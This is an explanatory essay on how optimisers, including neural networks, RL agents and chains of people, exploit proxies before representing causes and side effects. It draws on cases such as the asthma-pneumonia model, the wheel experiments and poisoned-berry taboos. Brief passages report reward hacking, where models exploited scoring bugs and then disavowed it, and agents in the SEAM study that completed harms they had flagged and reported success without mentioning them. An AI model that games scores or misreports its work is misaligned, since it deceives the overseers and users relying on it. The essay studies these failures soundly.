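# How optimisers learn proxies before they model causes and side effects

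## What it means to use a proxy before understanding its cause

An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score better on some measure and keeps them. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, is an optimiser. So is a chain of people who each improve a tool they inherited, and a trained system may become one too, with goals of its own. Optimisers often succeed by following a signal that has so far correlated with success. They can do this without representing why the signal works or the damage that following it causes. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long studied how such signals break down. It is less settled in what order a learner acquires these things, and in particular whether it exploits the signal before it represents the signal's cause and the harm.

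### A pneumonia model that learned the wrong lesson from asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, it rated a patient who died as higher-risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team also tried a less accurate learner that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

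The pattern in the data was real. Hospital staff usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. The records showed the asthma and the survival but not the intensive care that connected them. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the doctors called the intensive care explanation probable rather than certain, and that asthmatics probably also watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

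To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of asthmatics die if they get intensive care, 20% die without it, and 11% of other patients die. If every asthmatic gets intensive care, the records will show 50 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics and 110 per 1,000 other patients, and any competent learner will associate asthma with lower risk. The same pattern appears whenever more than 60% of asthmatics get intensive care, since at exactly 60% the two death rates are equal (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%). If the hospital then uses this rule to choose whom to send home, asthmatics will be near the top of the list. Without intensive care, 200 per 1,000 of them will die instead of 50.

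In the notation of causal inference, the learner estimated P(death | asthma), which is 5%. The hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%. The "do" marks an action someone takes, rather than something they only observe. Testing the model on further patients from the same records would not reveal the difference, because those patients also got intensive care. The first probability is enough for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma rule, because it improves the forecast.

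This case illustrates most of the terms needed for the larger question. The optimiser was the training procedure, which kept whatever best predicted the recorded deaths. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that someone pursues in place of the outcome they want because the two have gone together so far. Here the proxy was risk of death under the usual care, which stood in for risk of death at home. The asthma rule is a *heuristic*, a learned rule of the form "in this situation, do this", which needs no model of why it works. The doctors had a *causal model*, a representation of what would change if someone altered something, rather than of what tends to occur together. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so breaks its usual link with its causes, as when a hospital sends an asthmatic home and asthma no longer leads to intensive care. The 150 extra deaths per 1,000 are a *side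 effect*, a consequence of pursuing the proxy that the optimiser's measure records only later or not at all.

The team never put the neural network to use, so none of those deaths happened. They could have repaired the asthma problem, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its weight on asthma and change it by hand. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and it learned the same pattern. None of the 46 features in that dataset records whether a patient went to intensive care, so the learner could not have worked out the role of intensive care from more training on the same records.

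### Goodhart's law and its causal form

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They separate four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it, so the winners are on average worse than they look. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the system into unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal kind, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the relationship. In the adversarial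 kind, other agents with different goals break it.

The causal kind requires somebody to act on the system, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds need only a choice among things that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways for it to happen:

- The optimiser acts on a shared cause of proxy and goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill changes one of the things that made scores on two tests go together, and the scores then track each other less well.
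- The optimiser acts on an intermediate link in the chain between goal and proxy. Once it fixes that link, the two vary independently.
- The optimiser sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. Nobody learns more, and the grades no longer measure learning.

The pneumonia case most closely resembles the intermediate link, although Manheim and Garrabrant's chain runs from goal to proxy, while the hospital's runs from asthma to survival.

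An optimiser can have a correct causal model of the world before it acts and still go wrong by leaving out its own effect. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speed to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.

A *reward model* is a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then score longer answers higher, and training against it makes answers longer without making them better. In that paper's experiments, this causal kind of failure would look much like the regressional kind, so a disappointing score alone does not show which mechanism produced it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about software. Tests are a symptom of careful work, but a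 model can write passing tests without doing that work.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) presents a toy problem in which a learning agent can make the causal error. A dog wants to walk in the sun without its coat. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, governs the coming weather, and a barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten. The barometer also has a button that forces its reading to "high". The dog gains 8 points for going out without a coat in sunshine and loses 8 for doing so in rain. It also loses 1 point for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button.

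In the simplest version, high and low pressure are equally likely in every period. When the barometer reads high without the button being pressed, sunshine follows 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for when the barometer is wrong and the weather doesn't match the pressure). A walk without a coat then averages 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8, or about 5.1 points. After a button press, the reading carries no information about the weather, so sunshine follows half the time and the same walk averages zero points.

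Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, on this problem ten times each. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then walk out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05 points. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15. When Ashton made the pressure visible, DQN stopped pressing the button.

Ashton suggests that the likely cause is how DQN stores experience. Its memory does not keep the action that came before each reading, so it mixes good walks that followed genuine readings with bad walks that followed button presses. This is a failure of *credit assignment*, the task of working out which earlier action produced a later reward or loss.

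In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a model that learns on a causal structure without taking it into account can end up with a proxy that no longer matches the goal. Their formalism includes a true goal, a proxy, the variables from which the model learns and, in some cases, hidden variables. They distinguish three arrangements of these: ordinary confounding, where a common factor influences both proxy and goal; a new structure they call mirror confounding; and a cascading structure they adapt from earlier work.

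A mismatch between proxy and goal need not be harmful, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) leaves causal structure aside and examines how selecting ever higher values of a proxy M = G + ξ affects the goal G, where ξ is the discrepancy. In the benign case, G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more. The correlation between M and G then fades to zero among the top scorers, yet the average value of G keeps rising. For example, if G and ξ are independent with variances of 4 and 1, G averages about 80% of a high threshold on M. In another case, the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values are fairly common) and large discrepancies go with small values of G, so the same selection drives G down to its minimum. In the benign case, a learner may therefore exploit a flawed proxy indefinitely and have no harm to discover.

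### A hypothesised order of learning

Where there is harm, these pieces suggest a sequence:

1. The learner exploits the proxy.
2. It comes to represent the causal basis of the proxy, meaning why the proxy has gone along with success and what would break the link.
3. It comes to represent the harm that pursuing the proxy does.
4. Its behaviour changes.

Harm has a formal causal definition, but the everyday sense is enough here, in which harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

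The main reason to expect this order is that the steps require different kinds of experience. A learner can exploit a proxy using only a correlation, which is present in every batch of data. To learn why the correlation holds, it usually needs cases in which something changed the proxy independently of its usual causes, or an explanation from someone who already knows. Harm is even harder to learn about, because the measure omits it or registers it late. To change its behaviour, the learner also needs some pressure that makes avoiding the harm worthwhile.

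The sequence can fail in several ways. The pneumonia model stopped at the first step, and so did DQN, even after 100,000 practice episodes. A2C avoided the button, but that does not prove it had a causal model, since "wait until the reading is high" is a heuristic that happens to work well. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating and its consequences before they are trained on a particular task, so they may start with the second and third steps partly complete and learn to exploit the proxy last.

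The four steps come from several literatures, and no single work sets them all out. The law about targets comes from economics, and the distinction between observing and intervening comes from causal inference. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* proposes a common mechanism, "proxy failure", for neuroscience, economics and ecology, in which selection on an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closest to tracking the order in which a single system learns. It uses a model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions and its internal activity, but does not cover side effects.

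### Three senses of recognising harm

The third step is ambiguous because a learner can "recognise" a harm in three senses. It can contain information about the harm, which a researcher could read from the network's internal activity. It can state the harm when asked, or it can act on the information. Either of the first two can be true without the third, so finding the information inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

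*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents' judgements about a task with what they do when operating a computer for a user. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning. When models that reason in writing before answering were shown the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, they answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched safe tasks. When they worked as agents on the same pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, including many they had identified: they had answered "stop" on more than four-fifths of the tasks where they caused harm.

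Ignorance of the facts does not explain this, because the agents had opened the decisive page in nearly every run. Proprietary models did much better, completing the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations also left at least a third of the safe tasks undone. Zhou and colleagues' results show that what a model states can differ from what it does. They do not show whether stating or acting develops first in training, because the study tested finished models.

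A similar split appears in *reward hacking*, earning a high score in training or testing while failing the intended task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, but disavowed such strategies when asked.

Researchers can estimate when each step happens by saving copies of a model during training, known as *checkpoints*, and testing each copy for each sense of recognition. The *onset* of a step is the first point in training at which the measured quantity passes a stated threshold. The measured order depends partly on the thresholds and on the sensitivity of each test. For example, a very sensitive test of internal activity can make knowledge seem to develop before behaviour when a less sensitive test would not.

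The people who oversee a learner can find out about a harm before or after the learner does. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, agents often wrote down the conflict, confirmed the booking anyway and reported success without mentioning it, so users did not know about a harm that the agent had already described. In the pneumonia project, the researchers spotted the asthma rule and took it to the doctors at their next meeting, whereas the model had no information about intensive care. But only about two decades later, when they had a model they could read, did the researchers notice that patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain also appeared to be at lower risk, presumably for the same reason.

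## People who improved a wheel without understanding it

Anthropologists disagree about how humans came to make tools as good as bows and kayaks. On the "cognitive niche" view, people can invent and refine a tool within a lifetime because they reason about cause and effect. On the "cultural niche" view, people copy what works and keep small improvements, so a tool can become very good over generations even if none of its makers understands it. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the cultural view in Lille, France, with an experiment that measured performance and understanding separately.

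### The wheel and its physics

The researchers built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long, and the aim was to make it reach the end sooner. Two physical properties determine how long the descent takes.

- The *moment of inertia* is the wheel's resistance to changes in its spin. A weight of mass m at distance r from the axle adds mr² to it, so a weight twice as far out contributes four times as much. Weights close to the axle make the wheel faster.
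- The *centre of mass* is the wheel's balance point. When opposite weights are equally far out, it lies on the axle. If the track descends to the right, moving the top or right-hand weight outwards shifts the balance point towards the upper right, and gravity then gives the wheel a better start.

These two properties conflict, because moving a weight outwards for a better start also raises the moment of inertia. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex later simulated the wheel on a computer in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*. The best arrangement they found had the top weight at position 5, the right-hand weight at 3 and the other two at 1, the innermost position.

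In the basic version of the Lille experiment, 70 students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after each one. Everyone except the first in a chain could also see the last two arrangements their predecessor had tried, with the speeds. The students earned money for their own wheels and for their successor's first two, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

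After the five attempts, each student took a ten-question test. For each question, the student saw two wheels and said which would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. Someone guessing at random would average 3.3 correct answers.

### Faster wheels and flat test scores

On their last attempt, first-generation students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7, or about 25 seconds for a metre. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap. The average test score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Students with a background in physics or engineering did no better on the test than the others.

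The flat scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.34 to +0.25 points per generation, and the upper end would amount to one more correct answer by the fifth generation. There was also little reason to expect later students to understand more, because the fifth student in a chain inherited better wheels than the second but had no more attempts or examples. The experiment does show that a chain of students can greatly improve a wheel without a matching rise in their understanding.

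### Theories that narrowed the search

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, which had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the first set of chains. The students' test scores rose by an estimated 0.44 points more per generation than in the first set, but from a lower estimated starting point. Only the last generation scored slightly higher than its counterpart in the first set.

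Most of the theories were simple. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia alone, 17 about the centre of mass alone, 6 about both and 18 about neither. Students who inherited an inertia theory mostly built compact, symmetrical wheels. They later answered the inertia questions better than students without a theory, but the centre-of-mass questions worse. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory had the opposite results on both sets of questions.

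This probably happened because the theories changed which wheels people tried. Some students without a theory happened to build only symmetrical wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. The wheel had only two relevant properties, so the gain in understanding one roughly cancelled the loss in understanding the other. A bow has many more, and understanding one better is unlikely to make up for neglecting the rest.

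A wrong theory can therefore be worse than no theory. Someone with a wrong theory may spend all five attempts on wheels that fit it, and never test a relevant property that someone without a theory might vary by accident. Suppose a person believes the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones, and moves the weights in matching pairs. The centre of mass stays on the axle, so they never see what happens when it shifts. The wheel can still get faster if all four weights move inwards, and the improvement will seem to confirm the theory.

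In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested that misleading theory alongside a correct theory, an inertia theory and a centre-of-mass theory. They gave each theory to 40 people and gave no theory to another 40. After five attempts with accurate feedback, 30% of the people given the misleading theory offered it as their own explanation. Nobody in the group without a theory arrived at it. People given a theory tried about as many different arrangements as people without one, but they concentrated on arrangements that fitted the theory.

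It was less clear whether the misleading theory reduced the wheel's speed. The researchers had predicted that it would hurt performance, but on the final wheel the group with this theory did about as well as the group without a theory. The group with the misleading theory seemed to improve more slowly over the earlier attempts, though the interval for that difference included zero.

Derex and colleagues also describe a case from engineering. Early designers of aircraft gas turbines attached each blade to the disc too close to the blade's hot part, which overheated the disc. They had to use a dense, expensive and less reliable steel, and took almost a decade to solve the problem by moving the attachment point farther away.

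Of the people who received the correct theory, 47% built a final wheel that matched it, compared with none in the group without a theory, and on average they performed better. But along with an explanation, the theory gave instructions to keep every weight close to the axle except the top one, which should be a bit farther out. People could follow these instructions without understanding why they worked.

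### Did the students know more than the test showed?

In the Lille data, the students' wheels tended to have their centre of mass on the axle or towards the upper right, which is the helpful direction. This contradicts *It is not necessary to understand a technology*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research centre, which described the arrangements as "more or less random". Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, gave the same point as his main reservation in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*: "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques." He noted that students avoided arrangements that reduced both acceleration and speed. The Lille researchers agree that such intuitions sped up progress. The students seem to have had some causal knowledge before they started, which would also explain why they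 scored above chance.

Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. "No difference" was never the right answer, so a student who expected the three options to be equally common would lose about a third of the marks. This would lower scores in every generation and could make a small rise harder to detect, although it would not by itself make the scores flat. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without that option and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. They report in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding rose along with speed in the new experiment. This weakens the claim that understanding stays flat, but it does not show that understanding drove the improvement, because people may have learned more from working with better wheels.

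A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, and wheels again got faster. They also scored each written theory from 0 to 4 for accuracy, and the scores rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the ten-question test were unrelated to wheel speed. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

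This is a reasonable criticism of the test, but the written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first person in each chain inherited a theory, and the 2025 experiment showed that people often repeat the theory they receive, whether or not it is right. A good theory could therefore spread down a chain without each person understanding it. Speed would rise over the same generations, so theories and speed could improve together even if neither caused the other.

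Saral and colleagues took a more direct approach by controlling whether there was anything to understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, each with three conditions:

- People adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
- People moved four sliders with no mention of a wheel, but the payoffs were the same as for the wheel.
- People moved the same sliders, but the researchers had shuffled the payoffs among the arrangements, so there was no pattern to learn. A chain could improve only by chance discoveries that later members kept.

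Payoffs rose across generations even in the shuffled condition, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence per attempt. People using sliders with a real pattern earned about 11 pence more per attempt, but their payoffs did not rise reliably faster across generations. Part of their lead was accidental, because beginners liked symmetrical arrangements and symmetrical wheels always roll.

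The second experiment removed this head start by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels. The advantage of having a real pattern fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. After that, the better arrangements were close to ones that failed to roll, and a rough idea of what worked was less useful. In both experiments, people who saw the wheel did no better than people who saw only sliders with the same payoffs. These results suggest that causal reasoning speeds up early progress, but that a chain of people can improve the wheel without it.

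How much causal reasoning even the successful slider groups needed depends on how we define it. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes argues that researchers must distinguish it from associative learning. The paper discusses a proposal that associations concern observable events, while technical reasoning concerns unobservable things such as forces. By that standard, someone who discovers that moving the top slider outwards raises the payoff has learned a heuristic. That heuristic is still better grounded than the pneumonia model's asthma rule, because these people moved the sliders and saw what changed, so they knew what an intervention would do, though not why.

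The wheel experiments cannot show whether or when people would recognise a harm that their score left out, because the researchers built no hidden harm into the task. In Lille, speed was both the goal and the measure, and no arrangement of the wheel did damage that appeared later. A student who did not understand the wheel lost only a little money. The question of whether people notice unmeasured harm also arises for food taboos that protect people who do not know why.

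### Hadza bow-makers

Results from students who spend 20 minutes with an unfamiliar wheel may not apply to people who make a tool all their lives. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat farther from the bow. The researchers compared the answers with engineering research.

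The bow-makers understood only some of the mechanical trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. No one stood out as an expert in how bows work, and older men did not know more than younger ones, which suggests that causal knowledge does not come simply from long practice.

The age comparison is limited because the researchers compared men of different ages and did not follow anyone over time. Hadza boys begin making bows as young as three, so a 15-year-old may already have learned most of what practice can teach. Interviews may also miss knowledge that makers use while shaping the wood but cannot easily put into words. Högberg and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the wheel test. Harris does not treat the cognitive and cultural views as mutually exclusive, since the bow-makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of some features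 than of others.

Bows also involve a trade-off that the wheel did not. Some of the interview questions concerned noise, and Saral and colleagues describe a bowstring adjustment that makes the arrow faster but increases vibration, leaving the bow worse overall. A maker who cared only about arrow speed could miss this, although a hunter can hear the noise on the first shot.

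## Simulated foragers and a berry that poisons them later

Some harms appear long after the act that causes them. People who live mainly on maize can develop pellagra, a niacin deficiency that can cause dementia and death. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) recount in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that some Latin American groups add ash to the cooking pot, which helps the body absorb niacin. The cooks generally explain this only as tradition. The researchers simulated a society with a slow-acting poison to study how a rule can protect learners who do not know its purpose. They published the full study as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

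The simulated foragers learn by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually shifting towards those that bring more reward. Each of the 12 agents has its own neural network, and eight play in each episode of 1,000 time steps. They start by acting randomly in a small two-dimensional world, where they see only the coloured squares around them. Berries come in 24 colours, grow back quickly and give 4 points each.

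Pink berries also give 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent eats one, its later berries are worth only 1 point each. The immediate reward is the proxy, and the loss of later reward is the side effect. Unlike the deaths in the pneumonia example, this side effect lowers the learner's own score, but only after a delay.

### Why the delay hides the cause

To avoid pink berries on its own, an agent has to solve a credit assignment problem. If it eats one berry every 10 steps, it has eaten nine other berries since the pink one by the time its reward drops, and it may also have met several other agents. Any of these events could have caused the drop, and nothing on the screen shows that the agent is poisoned. If the poison lasts for the rest of the episode, as the payoff rule implies, a second pink berry changes nothing, so an agent that eats every colour sees at most one informative drop per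 episode.

The training method made this harder because the networks learned from stretches of 100 steps, and a bite and its first effect never fell within the same stretch. An agent could still connect the two through its running estimate of future reward, but only if that estimate had first begun to drop after the agent ate a pink berry.

In the version without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. The share of time they spent poisoned did not fall over about a billion training steps, equivalent to a million episodes.

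### Not knowing about a harm and not giving it weight

An agent might also keep eating pink berries because it gives little weight to distant losses. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ is short-sighted.

Suppose again that an agent eats every 10 steps, and that it can go on eating forever. A pink berry costs it 3 points at step 100, another 3 at step 110, and so on. The present value of these losses is

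3γ¹⁰⁰ + 3γ¹¹⁰ + 3γ¹²⁰ + … = 3γ¹⁰⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰).

With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses total about 11.5 points. The berry gives 4 points, so eating it is worse than eating nothing on that step. With γ = 0.95, the same losses total about 0.04 points. An agent that understood the poison perfectly would still eat the berry, because waiting even one step for a harmless berry would lose more (0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points). The break-even γ is about 0.984.

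Köster and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At that value, avoiding the poison is worthwhile for any agent that eats at least once every 30 steps or so, and berries were plentiful. The agents without rules therefore seem to have failed to learn about the harm, rather than learned about it and discounted it too heavily for it to matter.

Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell these explanations apart. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one path gives 10 points immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent and a very far-sighted one both take the first path, but only the far-sighted agent takes it because of the later loss.

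Experiments with people can separate the explanations by telling participants about the harm. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* pooled three experiments in which 404 people could earn points through two actions, one of which also led to penalties. About a quarter of them learned from experience to avoid the penalised action. Nearly half had not known which action caused the penalties, and avoided it only after the researchers told them. The remaining 27% did not avoid it even after being told.

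Low concern about losses does not seem to explain that last group's choices either. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* found no difference between the groups in how they valued outcomes. People who kept choosing the penalised action did not use the explanation they had received, and they described their choices as the best way to earn points.

### Two taboos and a punishing beam

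The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- With *no rules*, agents could eat any berry without social consequences.
- With the *important rule*, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see its own mark.
- With the *silly rule*, pink berries were taboo, and so was one harmless berry. Eating either produced the same mark.

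In all three conditions, an agent could fire a "punishing beam" at another agent. The payoffs depended on whether the target had a mark, and a successful punishment removed the mark.

| Target | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Points for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishment therefore always lost the group points, and a taboo could raise the group's total only if it prevented enough poisoning to make up for that loss. Under both sets of taboos, groups quickly came to spend less time poisoned than groups in the no-rules condition and, after the initial learning, earned more in total.

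The agents acquired this behaviour in a consistent order. They first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, which harms both sides. They then got better at finding and punishing marked agents, so successful punishments rose sharply. They started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments declined because there were fewer offenders.

The taboo works because it imposes a large loss soon after the agent eats the berry. When an agent loses 35 points a few steps after eating a pink berry, few other events could explain the loss. The agent does not need to learn that the berry is poisonous, that the poison takes 100 steps to act, or that later berries will give less reward. The people who wrote the rule already knew which berry was harmful and built that knowledge into it.

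A quick punishment would also help an agent that discounts the future too steeply for the poison to affect its choices. With γ = 0.95, a 35-point punishment five steps away is equivalent to losing about 27 points now, compared with 0.04 for the poison. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid pink berries even if the others punished it only one time in six.

### Why the pointless taboo helped

For part of training, groups with two taboos, one of them on a harmless berry, earned more than groups with one, even though the extra taboo made agents give up food and spend points on punishing each other. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, from roughly 300 to 600 million steps. The results for the fourth and fifth periods survived a correction for making ten comparisons.

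Their explanation is that punishing takes the same skills whichever taboo berry an offender ate, while obeying a taboo requires recognising the particular berry. To punish, an agent has to recognise the mark on an offender, chase the offender and aim. A second taboo produces more offenders early in training, which gives everyone more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes faster and more reliable, so agents learn sooner to avoid both taboo berries. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, even though twice as many kinds of berry were taboo.

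Differences between populations fit this account. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker among the 15 with two taboos (r = −0.39) and could easily have arisen by chance.

These correlations might have a common cause, because agents in a group constantly affect one another. The researchers therefore placed saved copies of single agents in an otherwise empty room with one object and timed how long they took to approach it or shoot at it. Agents from the two-taboo condition were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat a pink berry. Testing agents alone separates what they had learned from the effects of the group around them, but it does not fully prove that early punishment caused the later avoidance.

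The second taboo had another benefit in the 2020 version of the study, where some populations with one taboo relapsed into frequently punishing innocent agents but populations with two did not. However, populations with two taboos earned more total reward only in the middle of training. Once agents have learned to enforce the important rule, they learn little more from the second taboo, and it still reduces their reward.

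### How learning time grows with delay

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct theoretical result on this question. The paper analyses temporal-difference learning, a common method that keeps an estimate of the future reward after each action. At every step, the method moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. The effect of a reward at the end of an episode therefore spreads back one step per episode.

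They prove that if all estimates start at zero, an action i steps before the end receives its first correction no earlier than episode i, and that this correction is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With α = 0.1 and a 10-step delay, the correction is one hundred-billionth of the reward. Some versions of the method spread each reward over many earlier steps, with a weight that is multiplied by a constant factor for each step back. With a factor of 0.9, an action 100 steps back gets about 1/38,000 of the full correction.

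A tiny first correction does not by itself make learning exponentially slow, because later corrections are larger. If an agent follows the same route in every episode, the estimate i steps back reaches half its final value after about (i + 1)/α episodes. With α = 0.1, this takes about 1,000 episodes for a 100-step delay and 2,000 for a 200-step delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning is exponentially slow in the more general case, where chance or exploration makes the route vary. The foragers' world is much closer to that case.

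The researchers tested the idea with a simulated time bomb. An agent earns small immediate rewards for running away and small penalties for approaching the bomb. If it reaches the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 points at the end of the episode. Running away is the proxy, and the agent has to give it up for a reward that comes only later. The researchers' method learned the task faster than three standard methods at every delay, and its lead over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay.

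Their method trains a separate network to predict an episode's total reward while the episode is still running. Whenever the prediction changes, the learner immediately receives a reward or penalty equal to the change. In the berry simulation, a well-trained predictor would lower its prediction as soon as an agent ate a pink berry, and the agent would be penalised at that moment. This has much the same effect as the taboo, but the system has to find the pattern on its own. The predictor needs only a correlation between pink berries and low totals, so success would not show that it had a causal model.

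Delay does not always have such a large effect. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and receives most of its reward for ending near a target. The time it takes to learn to reach the target does not grow with the number of steps, but it can grow exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target, because an agent that almost never hits the target gets almost no information. More steps only add a relatively short later phase, in which the agent learns a more efficient path.

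This result counts against a general claim that delay makes learning exponentially slow, but two features of the model make credit assignment easier than it is for the foragers. Every velocity contributes to the final position, so no single decisive action is hidden among irrelevant ones. The model also follows only the average update, leaving out the random variation that is a large part of what hides the pink berry's effect. A survey of language-model training, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), likewise says that episode length alone does not determine how noisy learning becomes.

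The foragers provide only indirect evidence about the effect of delay. In the 2020 experiments, Köster and colleagues varied the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps and found that the second taboo tended to help more at longer delays, though not at every increase. But changing the delay changed both how hard the harm was to discover and how much avoiding it was worth. With γ = 0.99 and a berry every 10 steps, the discounted losses are about 19 points at a delay of 50 steps and 7 at 150.

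Some animals can learn about delayed poisons without a taboo. Mice learn to associate a new flavour, but not a familiar one, with illness that comes well after a meal. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain reactivates its representation of the flavour after the meal, which helps connect the flavour with the illness. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) identify a chemical signal that may also help connect them across the delay. The tendency to blame new flavours greatly reduces the number of possible causes. Köster's foragers had no such bias, and they met the same 24 berries in every episode.

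### Getting causal knowledge from someone else

Recent methods for delayed outcomes often rely on causal knowledge from outside the learner. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) showed a language model an episode's record and asked which earlier events had contributed to the outcome. They then moved the reward to those events before the learner updated. They tested this in Crafter, a game about gathering materials to make tools, with all the reward for tool-making given at the end of each episode. A standard learner performed close to random play. The new method did slightly better than a rival method in 150-step episodes and scored about twice as high in 1,000-step episodes.

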